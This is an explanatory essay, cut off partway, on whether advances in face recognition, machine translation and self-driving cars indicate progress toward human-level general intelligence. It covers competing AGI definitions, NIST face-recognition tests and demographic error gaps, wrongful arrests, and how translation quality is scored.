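# Face recognition, machine translation and self-driving cars: does their progress show movement toward human-level general intelligence?

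## The question, the three technologies and what would count as evidence

In face recognition, machine translation and automated driving, computers now do, at least in some settings, what only people could do a generation ago. Border gates match travellers to their passports, phones translate menus and conversations, and taxis carry passengers without drivers in several American cities. Researchers worked on all three technologies for decades with modest results. Progress sped up after about 2012, when they began using neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and the large amounts of processing power these programs need.

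Recognizing faces, translating and driving all seem to take intelligence when people do them, so each advance has raised the question of whether machines are also moving toward human-level general intelligence. A machine with that kind of intelligence could do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. Many researchers call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

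Driving shows why the answer is not obvious. On the streets they serve, the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, crash far less often per mile than human drivers. Yet Waymo recalled its fleet late in 2026 after some cars drove into closed freeway lanes (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A person who drives well can usually also interpret a row of cones, guess what a police officer's wave means, and learn an unrelated job. It is much less clear what other abilities a machine has if it drives well.

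A face recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. To check a passport, the system compares two lists. To search a police database, it compares one list with millions. In both cases it returns a match when the similarity passes a threshold that the operator sets. A machine translation system takes text or speech in one language and produces it in another. Current systems write the translation piece by piece, basing each choice on the whole source sentence and the words already written. An automated driving system uses cameras, other sensors and software to detect nearby road users, predict where they will go, choose a path, and control the steering and brakes. Engineers grade such systems from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision within stated places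 and conditions. A Level 5 car would need no supervision anywhere.

### How the systems learn

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words. It multiplies them by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and repeats this through many layers to produce an answer. A large network has billions of parameters, which start out random, so the network's first answers are nonsense.

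Training replaces the random values with useful ones. The training program runs the network on an example with a known answer and measures the error, which is how far the output is from that answer. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network might have a single parameter, *w*, which multiplies the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* is 2, the output is 4 and the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is −8, so *w* should go up. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4, the output becomes 4.8, and the error falls to 1.44. Real training does the same for billions of parameters at once, over millions or billions of examples. Engineers then test the network on examples not used in training,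 because a big enough network can memorise its training examples.

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A face recognition network learns from photographs labelled with the person's identity, and a translation network learns from sentences paired with human translations. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a 2021 chapter by a Stanford-hosted study panel, describes self-supervised learning at length. In this method, the program hides part of a text and the network has to fill it in. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody needs to label anything, and the training data can be as large as the stock of written language. A third method, reinforcement learning, replaces known answers with a reward signal, such as a won or lost game.

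A system's compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. People also use the word for the operations needed to run a finished system.

Engineers build and train a narrow system for one task, such as matching faces. A general model, usually a large language model, learns from broad data, and people can instruct the same model to do many tasks. The two can share nearly all of their techniques. AI100 gives the example of AlphaGo, the program from Google's sister company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A general method produced AlphaGo, but the program could only play Go. A general model is not necessarily a general intelligence, because that depends on the definition, and there are at least three serious ones.

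### Three definitions of human-level general intelligence

The most widely used definition combines breadth and level of performance. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on two scales, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" means about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that level, and is either narrow or general. General systems cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Competent AGI requires Competent performance on most cognitive tasks and is, according to the paper,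 the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

On this grid, a face matcher can reach Superhuman performance without becoming any more general. AlphaGo is at Exceptional in the narrow column, and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was at the lowest level in the general column.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme's two columns make generality an either-or matter, and they proposed five degrees of it instead. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also treats generality as something an individual can have more or less of. The objection seems right, because a translation model that handles a hundred languages and any subject matter is much broader than a Go program, yet the scheme puts both in the narrow column.

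A different approach is to measure how much of the human mind a machine can match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The list has ten headings, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

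A total like 57% hides that zero. Google DeepMind's own follow-up to the levels scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by not giving a total. It proposes its own list of ten faculties, private test tasks for each, and a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile gives, for each faculty, the share of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage.

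In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built into it and how much experience it has had. He argues that developers with unlimited data can reach any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone is weak evidence of a system's ability to learn, and no list of skills, however long, could settle whether a system is generally intelligent. On this view, two programs that translate equally well would differ in intelligence if one had needed a thousand times more text than the other.

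These definitions can lead to different judgments of the same machine. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in a category whose description includes learning new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT at the time, at zero for both long-term memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning. Much of the difference depends on what counts as learning, because a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples within one conversation and keep none of it for the next.

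These accounts would also disagree about a perfect driverless car, which would be a large step toward general intelligence on one and almost no progress on another. Chollet classes a Level 5 car as "broad generalization", the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a whole domain of activity, which he places one step below human generality. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out of their score. They also have no entry for translation between languages, though they test reading and writing closely. Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for general intelligence.

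In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher in business administration, argues that the three definitions above measure different quantities, so their disagreement is not just a result of the science being young. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim met only a looser standard that counts little besides task performance. It failed all three definitions above, each for a different reason. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact verdicts deserve only modest weight, but anyone can check from the definitions that they measure different things.

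The confusion has practical effects. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips OpenAI used to train the model. Researchers pushed back at once, and The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* traces the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition. The two sides could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about the label. This is a good reason to ask which of the three quantities a result in face recognition, translation or driving bears on.

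### How to weigh the evidence

There is a standard rule for deciding how much an observation should move an opinion. An observation supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In terms of odds, with *H* for the hypothesis and *E* for the observation:

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

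Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that machines are on a path to human-level general intelligence. They then learn that software translates news articles as well as professionals do. If they think this had a probability of 0.9 on that path and 0.6 otherwise, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If they think it had a probability of 0.85 without such a path, the ratio is only 1.06, and the chance rises to 21%. The same achievement is weaker evidence in the second case because they think it was more likely without such a path.

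Expert opinion about that second probability has shifted before. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) recall in *The limits of machine intelligence* that researchers once treated machine translation as a test of general intelligence. It lost that standing once systems did well using techniques that did not carry over to other problems. In the terms of the rule, people had thought good translation very unlikely without general intelligence, and these systems showed that they were wrong.

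The rule also guards against counting the same evidence three times. If progress in face recognition, translation and driving each had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them to get about 3.4 would be valid only if the three were independent once the hypothesis is fixed. They are not, because all three rely on the same kind of network and the same growth in processing power. Someone who knows that neural networks succeeded at one of these tasks should be less surprised when they succeed at another, whatever that person believes about general intelligence. The combined ratio could well be much nearer to 1.5.

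The same calculation applies to failures, but the result depends on the hypothesis. If a fleet of self-driving cars drives into closed lanes, that is strong evidence against the idea that the cars already have human-level general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they are progress toward it, because a system halfway there would make such mistakes too.

It helps to set probabilities in advance, because almost any result can look expected afterward. Chollet did roughly this in the spring of 2026, when he had just released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the best models scored below 1%. He said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra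 on ARC-AGI-3*. By Chollet's standard that is evidence of such progress, though how much depends on what the software around the model contributed. With OpenAI's software instead of the testers', the score was 99.9%, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

### Two readings of the same progress

On one reading, the gains in the three technologies come from a general advance: training large networks on a lot of data with a lot of compute works on faces, sentences and traffic because it would work on nearly anything. Shevlin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that bigger networks with more compute might turn out to be all that general intelligence needs. If this reading is right, gains in all three fields should follow compute. Learning one task should make the next easier to learn, and general models should come to do the work of narrow systems without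 separate engineering for each job. Errors in unusual situations should also become rarer as the systems grow.

On the other reading, the gains are separate solutions to separate problems. Each product has its own data, sensors and years of engineering, and can do only what its makers prepared it for. Good face matching would then be little evidence of driving ability, and neither skill would be much evidence of an ability to learn a new trade. Error rates in each field could become tiny without bringing general intelligence any closer.

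AI100's remark about Go suggests that both readings could be partly right, because a general method can produce narrow products. The balance between the two readings may also differ by technology. Large language models, which are not built only for translation, now translate well enough to do the job of a narrow system, whereas Waymo's software still only drives.

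## Face recognition: blind tests on hidden photographs

Face recognition has the best measurements of the three technologies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested how well developers' software searches for faces since 2002, using its own collections of photographs, most of which developers never see. The results show how fast the software has improved and which kinds of photograph it still fails on.

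### From photograph to match

*Face Recognition*, a conference talk by Grother (2026) of NIST, describes how the software finds a face in a picture, aligns it so that the features sit in a standard position, and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The system compares two templates to get a similarity score, which it checks against its threshold.

Suppose a template had only three numbers. Photograph A gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), photograph B gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and photograph C gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common way to score a pair is to multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. A and B then score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, while A and C score 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would report that A and B show the same person and that A and C do not. Real templates are much longer, and their length varies by developer. Those in NIST's *Face Recognition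 Vendor Test* (2019) ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. Each developer also uses its own scale for the score, and the score is not the probability that the two photographs show the same person.

The network has to learn to produce useful lists. In one well-known method, which Google researchers described in 2015 for their system FaceNet, the training program takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It computes the error as

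error = max(0, *d*(same) − *d*(different) + *m*)

Here *d*(same) is the squared distance between the templates of the two photographs of one person, *d*(different) is the squared distance between one of those templates and the stranger's, and *m* is a margin. If the distances are 0.9 and 0.8 and the margin is 0.2, the error is 0.3, and the program adjusts the parameters to shrink the first distance and increase the second. Once the second distance exceeds the first by at least the margin, the error is zero and that trio no longer changes the parameters. Over millions of trios, templates of the same person move closer together and those of different people move apart. Many later systems train the network to name the person in each training photograph, also with a margin, which has much the same effect.

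An operator can add someone who was not in the training photographs to the database with one photograph and no further training. This apparently fast learning depends on earlier training with many other faces. Early research systems learned from around ten thousand people, and later ones from around ten million, according to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018).

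### How NIST runs the tests

A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which hides how the method works, and NIST runs it on its own machines without training or adjusting it. Any organisation in the world can enter for free. The main collection in the 2018 test held 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people. Smaller collections held webcam pictures, press and amateur photographs, and faces cropped from surveillance video. The press and amateur photographs came from the internet, so developers may have trained on some of them without knowing it, but they had no access to the other collections. Developers get feedback between rounds and can enter again, which leaves some room for indirect tuning, though far less than a public benchmark does.

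NIST tests both passport-style checks of one photograph against another (one-to-one) and database searches (one-to-many). In one-to-many searches, the miss rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to find that person at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for someone who is not enrolled that return a match. In one-to-one tests, the software can reject two photographs of the same person or accept photographs of two different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts.

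Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, sometimes by a lot. In the 2018 test, a Microsoft algorithm searched a database of 12 million people, with one recent portrait each. When NIST counted a search as successful if the right person came first in the list, whatever the score, the algorithm failed in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 searches, it failed in 15.8%. In many of the extra failures, the right person was still first in the list but scored below the threshold.

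The size of the database matters too. If the software compares a photograph separately with *N* people, and each comparison has a false match rate *f*, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When the chance of a false match in a search is small, it is close to *N* × *f*, where *N* is the number of people in the database and *f* is the false match rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. About one in 2,000 visitors who are not on the list would set off an alarm. With 12 million people in the database and the same false match rate, each search would produce an average of 12 false matches. So a system that works well at a passport gate may be useless for searching a national database unless the operator sets a much stricter threshold. The formula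 does not apply to some newer algorithms, which use search methods whose false alarm rate hardly rises as the database grows.

### The record since 2010

Progress was slow between 2010 and 2013. NEC, the Japanese company with the most accurate software, cut its misses by about 30%, and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. Accuracy then improved much faster. In a search of 1.6 million people, the best algorithm of October 2013 failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches. In an exact repeat of the test, the best algorithm of June 2018 failed in 0.23%. By then, at least 28 developers had software that beat the 2013 winner. In the larger search of 12 million people, the best algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.19% of searches when the database held every earlier portrait of each person.

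Grother and colleagues attribute these gains to convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images and replaced or joined the older methods. They could not see inside the programs, and NIST's 2019 report cites discussions with developers in support of the same explanation. The tests measure the improvement well but cannot separate the effect of better designs from that of more data or compute.

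By the 2019 report, the two best algorithms left the right person out of the first 50 results in fewer than 0.1% of searches. The lowest miss rate, in a smaller database, was 58 misses in 154,549 searches. NIST staff examined the remaining failures. Some people had aged a lot or had bruised or bandaged faces. In other pictures, the software had picked up a second face, such as one printed on a T-shirt. Some "portraits" were side views or pictures of objects, and some files carried the wrong person's identity. When NIST removed the side views, objects and misidentified files, one NEC algorithm's failure rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13%, so at that level a good part of the measured error came from the test itself.

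Accuracy in matching portraits seems to have been close to its limit for several years. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared the ten best algorithms from the latest three years in NIST's one-to-one tables with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on police portraits had hardly changed, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on pairs of visa and border photographs, and by a factor of more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, but the underlying figures are NIST's. He also suggests that the police portrait results may be flat because the one-to-one test has become too easy. NIST's search tests, which require a much stricter threshold, still showed errors falling.

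Systems ranked well below the leaders are also accurate. In NIST's March 2025 search tables, the eleventh-placed system put the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million good portraits, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. A year later, NIST's one-to-one tables covered more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the system in 112th place on border photographs rejected 1.08% of matching pairs, at a threshold that accepted one in a million non-matching pairs. NIST had paused its tests in the summer of 2025 to install new computers and new photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, so small differences between results from before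 and after the pause may not mean much.

The larger recent gains are in video of people walking past without posing. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage.

| Footage | People in database | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
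| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Television news footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

NIST allowed between one and 200 false matches, depending on the dataset, so each row can be compared across years but not with other rows. The zeros are rounded. Most of the people in the footage were actors, at most 500 in any one set. Faces in television footage remained hard to recognise because celebrities often turn their heads far from the camera and their database pictures are also taken in uncontrolled conditions. At long range, the software could recognise cooperative people 300 metres away through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres.

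In June 2026 Grother gave a talk subtitled "a solved problem?" for which he put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten current algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from photographs taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in shadow and one in full profile. None of them found him from one other picture, and only one found him from another, in fifteenth place. A test on one face proves little about error rates, but it gives a sense of how much results vary between photographs. Grother's answer was a conditional yes. A search succeeds if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Identical twins remain an exception, because their scores are as high as those of one person photographed twice.

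### Machines against people

The first widely reported claim of near-human accuracy came in 2014. Facebook researchers trained a system called DeepFace on about 4.4 million photographs of roughly 4,000 people and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of celebrity pictures from the news. DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same person, and people were right about 97.5% of the time.

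The near-tie means less than it seems to because the benchmark tolerates a high false match rate, which Grother and colleagues say makes it an easy task. If the system's 2.65% of wrong answers were split evenly between false matches and missed matches, it would wrongly match about one in 40 pairs of photographs of different people. At that rate, comparing one face with 12 million people would produce about 300,000 false matches.

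In 2018, a team led by P. Jonathon Phillips of NIST published a harder and better-controlled comparison. The team chose 20 difficult pairs of face photographs, 12 of them showing the same person, and asked 184 people to rate each pair from strong confidence in a match to strong confidence in a mismatch. The participants included 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts, and 13 super-recognisers, who are unusually good at recognising faces by nature. The others were 30 professional reviewers with less training, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. The examiners could take up to three months. The team also tested four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

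Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The median scores were 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. The networks, from oldest to newest, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. In about two years, software went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical forensic examiner. Combining one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best network worked better than combining two examiners' ratings, which suggests that people and software made different mistakes.

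The test used only twenty pairs, so the exact ranking of the best network and the examiners is uncertain. The pairs also showed strangers. People are much better with faces they know well, so a test on friends and relatives might have favoured people. Software has kept improving since then, and there is no reason to think that people have. By 2025 Klare was asking whether the human labels might be mistaken when all ten top algorithms give the same "wrong" answer about a pair of portraits. Software now outperforms nearly everybody on good portraits of strangers. When the image is blurred and taken from above, with the face half turned away, whether software does better than people depends much more on the software and the picture.

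### Why most alerts can be false

Even with a low false alarm rate, most alerts can be wrong if almost everyone the system scans is not on a wanted list. Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on the list, and the system raises one false alarm per 1,000 people who are not. That produces about 100 false alerts. Even if the system catches all 20 wanted people, only 20 of about 120 alerts, or one in six, will be right. If it misses 10% of the wanted people, 18 alerts will be right and about 100 will still be false.

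The number of false alerts depends heavily on the threshold. At one false alarm per 10,000 people, the same crowd would produce about 10 false alerts, and most alerts would be correct. In NIST's casino example, 10,000 visitors a day would produce five false alarms, few enough for staff to check each one by taking another photograph or looking at the person's car and companions.

Police forces that use live systems say they allow far fewer false alerts than one in 1,000 faces. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 would usually produce none. The figure is the force's own and covers only false alerts. The miss rate of a live deployment can't be measured, because nobody can count the wanted people who walked past without an alert. NIST can measure misses in its tests because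 it knows who is in each photograph.

### Poor images and uneven errors

Blur, bad light, low resolution and turned heads mostly cause misses, but very poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows this with a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a larger photograph of somebody else. The networks had not trained on images like it, and their output on such images is unreliable. An operator who assumes that a bad photograph can only lead to a failed search may therefore trust a false match.

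In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms had higher false match rates for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the old and the very young. Some algorithms from Asian developers were exceptions. NIST's current test, described in the 2025 explanation, searches visa-style photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 people. It covers women and men born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. The test uses the same threshold for every search with a given algorithm, because a working system usually cannot change its settings for each face.

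With one algorithm, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman who wasn't in it had more chances to resemble someone who was. After correcting for this with the *N* × *f* approximation, the ratio is still about 60.

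Error rates in one-to-one comparisons are similarly uneven, and they also vary with age. At a threshold meant to accept about one in 33,000 pairs of photographs of different people, one algorithm accepted about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

NIST attributes the differences in false matches to training, because developers did not use diverse enough data or train their networks to equalise errors across groups. The Asian exceptions in 2019 fit that explanation. Differences in miss rates are much smaller and often come from how the photo was taken, for instance when a photographer underexposes darker skin. Some developers have narrowed the gaps since 2019. For software with a large gap, NIST recommends setting the threshold by the group with the most false matches, which increases misses for everyone.

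Critics have objected that NIST's pictures are too clean to predict performance on the street. NIST concedes that it does not have images with every possible defect. It replies that the differences in false matches appear even with good photographs, and that poor quality may widen or narrow the gap depending on the algorithm. This reply convincingly shows that the problem exists, but it is less useful to a police department that wants to know how large the problem is on its own cameras.

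### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop, after a face search matched a dim still from the shop's security video with his driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had not committed. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, again after a face search. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, since police do not always disclose their use of face searches.

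Defenders of the technology say these were failures of police work. After the Woodruff case, Detroit's police chief, James White, blamed poor investigation rather than the software. Police departments generally describe a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence. Defenders can also point to the NIST tables, where the best algorithms make very few errors on good portraits.

This reply has considerable merit because of how investigators use the software. A search for a suspect usually has no threshold, so it returns a fixed number of the most similar faces even when the culprit is not in the database. In NIST's terms, such a search has a false alarm rate of 100%, and rejecting innocent people is left entirely to the humans who review the list. NIST noted in its 2019 report that human reviewers make mistakes too.

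But the reply leaves out how the search affects later evidence. If the culprit is not among the millions of faces the software searches, the closest match will be an innocent person who looks unusually like the culprit. A witness who then sees that person's photograph in a line-up has a good reason to pick it. The witness seems to confirm the match, but both rest on the same resemblance. In Woodruff's case, the victim picked her photograph. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, the city agreed to stop making arrests or holding photo line-ups based only on face search results.

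The pharmacy chain Rite Aid made similar mistakes on a larger scale when it used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, found thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 it banned the company from using such systems for five years.

### What matching faces says about general ability

These cases show why the kind of photograph matters when reading NIST's results. A miss rate measured on police portraits is a poor guide to how well the software handles dim stills from a shop's ceiling camera, so NIST needs separate tests for those.

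In NIST's search test, the software receives images and returns similarity scores, so the test could not detect any other skill. NIST runs separate tests even for tasks that seem close to face matching, such as estimating a person's age, detecting a "morph" that blends two people's faces, or judging the quality of a photograph. A person who recognises a neighbour, by contrast, can usually also guess her age and notice that she looks tired.

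Face recognition networks generalise to people who were not in their training data, and increasingly to new poses and lighting. In Chollet's terms, this is still skill within one kind of task, which developers built up with millions of examples. Some general models can now compare faces too, but the NIST results here come from software built for faces.

The record does support the first half of the general-advance reading. Neural networks, a broad technique, replaced the older methods at dozens of competing companies within five years, and the gains were large on tests that nobody could prepare for in detail. This is good evidence that neural networks can learn a difficult perceptual skill from examples.

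## Written translation: ratings by professional translators

NIST can score a face match because it knows who is in each photograph. Translation has no single correct answer, since ten good translators will produce ten versions of a paragraph and all may be fine. Researchers therefore have to ask people who know both languages to judge a system's translations, and changing how they ask has changed the results more than once.

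Of the three technologies, translation is also the one in which general models have overtaken the systems built for the job.

### From grammar rules to instructions

The earliest translation programs, such as the one IBM and Georgetown University showed the press in 1954, used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, so their makers had to anticipate every construction. Words with several meanings were especially hard to translate. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that choosing between meanings can require knowledge of the world that dictionaries don't contain.

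Around 1990, IBM researchers began to replace the rules with statistics. Their programs went through large collections of human translations, such as the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, and estimated how often a word in one language corresponded to a word in the other. Later systems did this for short phrases. To translate a sentence *f* into English, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

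P(*e*) × P(*f* given *e*)

The first factor is how likely the sentence is as English, estimated from a large body of English text. The second is how likely *f* is as a translation of *e*, estimated from the phrase pairs. In the German sentence "Er saß auf der Bank", "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank, so the second factor hardly separates "He sat on the bench" from "He sat on the bank". The first factor favors "bench" because English texts mention far more people sitting on benches. These systems assembled sentences from pieces a few words long, so they often mistranslated a word when the context needed to interpret it was further away.

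Neural networks became the main method of machine translation in the mid-2010s, and Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016. Because they use the whole source sentence, their translations were much more fluent than those of earlier systems.

A general model also learns from translations, because its training text includes bilingual websites, subtitles and language textbooks. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, so a user can simply ask for a translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), a University of Amsterdam team prompted the model to act as a professional translator, named the two languages and asked for only the translation. A second prompt asked the model to translate the text again and improve on its first attempt. Users can also add conditions, for example that an error message must fit into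 20 characters. Classic translation engines accept at most a few fixed settings, such as a glossary or a formal tone.

### Why automatic scores mislead

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores for most of their daily work. The best known, BLEU, dates from 2002. It compares a system's translation with a human one, called the reference, and counts the words and the runs of two, three and four words that the two share:

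BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The factor *b* is below 1 if the translation is too short.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote". One system writes "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote". It matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 two-word runs, 3 of 6 three-word runs and 1 of 5 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU of 0.5. Another correctly writes "Following the vote, the minister stepped down on Monday", but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Real tests pool the counts over many sentences, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. As translations get better, more of their differences from the reference are valid alternative wordings, so the score becomes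 less informative.

Newer scores come from neural networks trained to imitate past human ratings. Some need no reference translation and compare the translation with the source text. These scores match human opinion better than older ones do, but they can miss obvious errors. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used networks of this kind to choose the best version of each. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were Indonesian texts that the program had mistaken for Malay, but the other errors were mostly real. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the scoring networks did not check which language a translation was in.

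The networks are also weakest at telling good translations from very good ones, which is where developers now need them most. Kanojia and colleagues compared three networks' scores with human ratings from 2025, using only the translations that people had rated highest. The correlations were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scoring networks have trouble with unfamiliar subjects as well. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) reports that their agreement with human raters was 0.78 to 0.83 on texts about chemistry, a field absent from their training data, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.96.

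Developers can also optimise for a score, deliberately or not. A system can generate dozens of candidate translations and submit the one that a scoring network rates highest. When the organisers of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) contest published an automatic ranking in August 2025, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that it might favour systems that do this. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it considerably below the best systems.

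### Marking errors

The WMT contest now uses error span annotation for most languages. A professional reads the source and the translation, highlights each mistake, labels it minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Finding the errors first makes it harder to give a good score to a translation that reads well but is inaccurate. MQM, a related but more detailed method, sorts errors into types such as mistranslation, omission or bad grammar, and computes the score from them. One common version deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

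Even careful raters disagree a lot about how many points a translation deserves. The Chinese company Tencent asked ten annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the ten scores for a translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The contest organisers therefore average many ratings and group systems together when the remaining difference between them could be due to chance.

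### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations of a test set. Bilingual raters scored sentences from the 2017 contest on a scale of 0 to 100, one at a time and without the rest of the article. The system's scores matched those of translations the team had commissioned from professionals, and were higher than those of the reference translations that came with the test.

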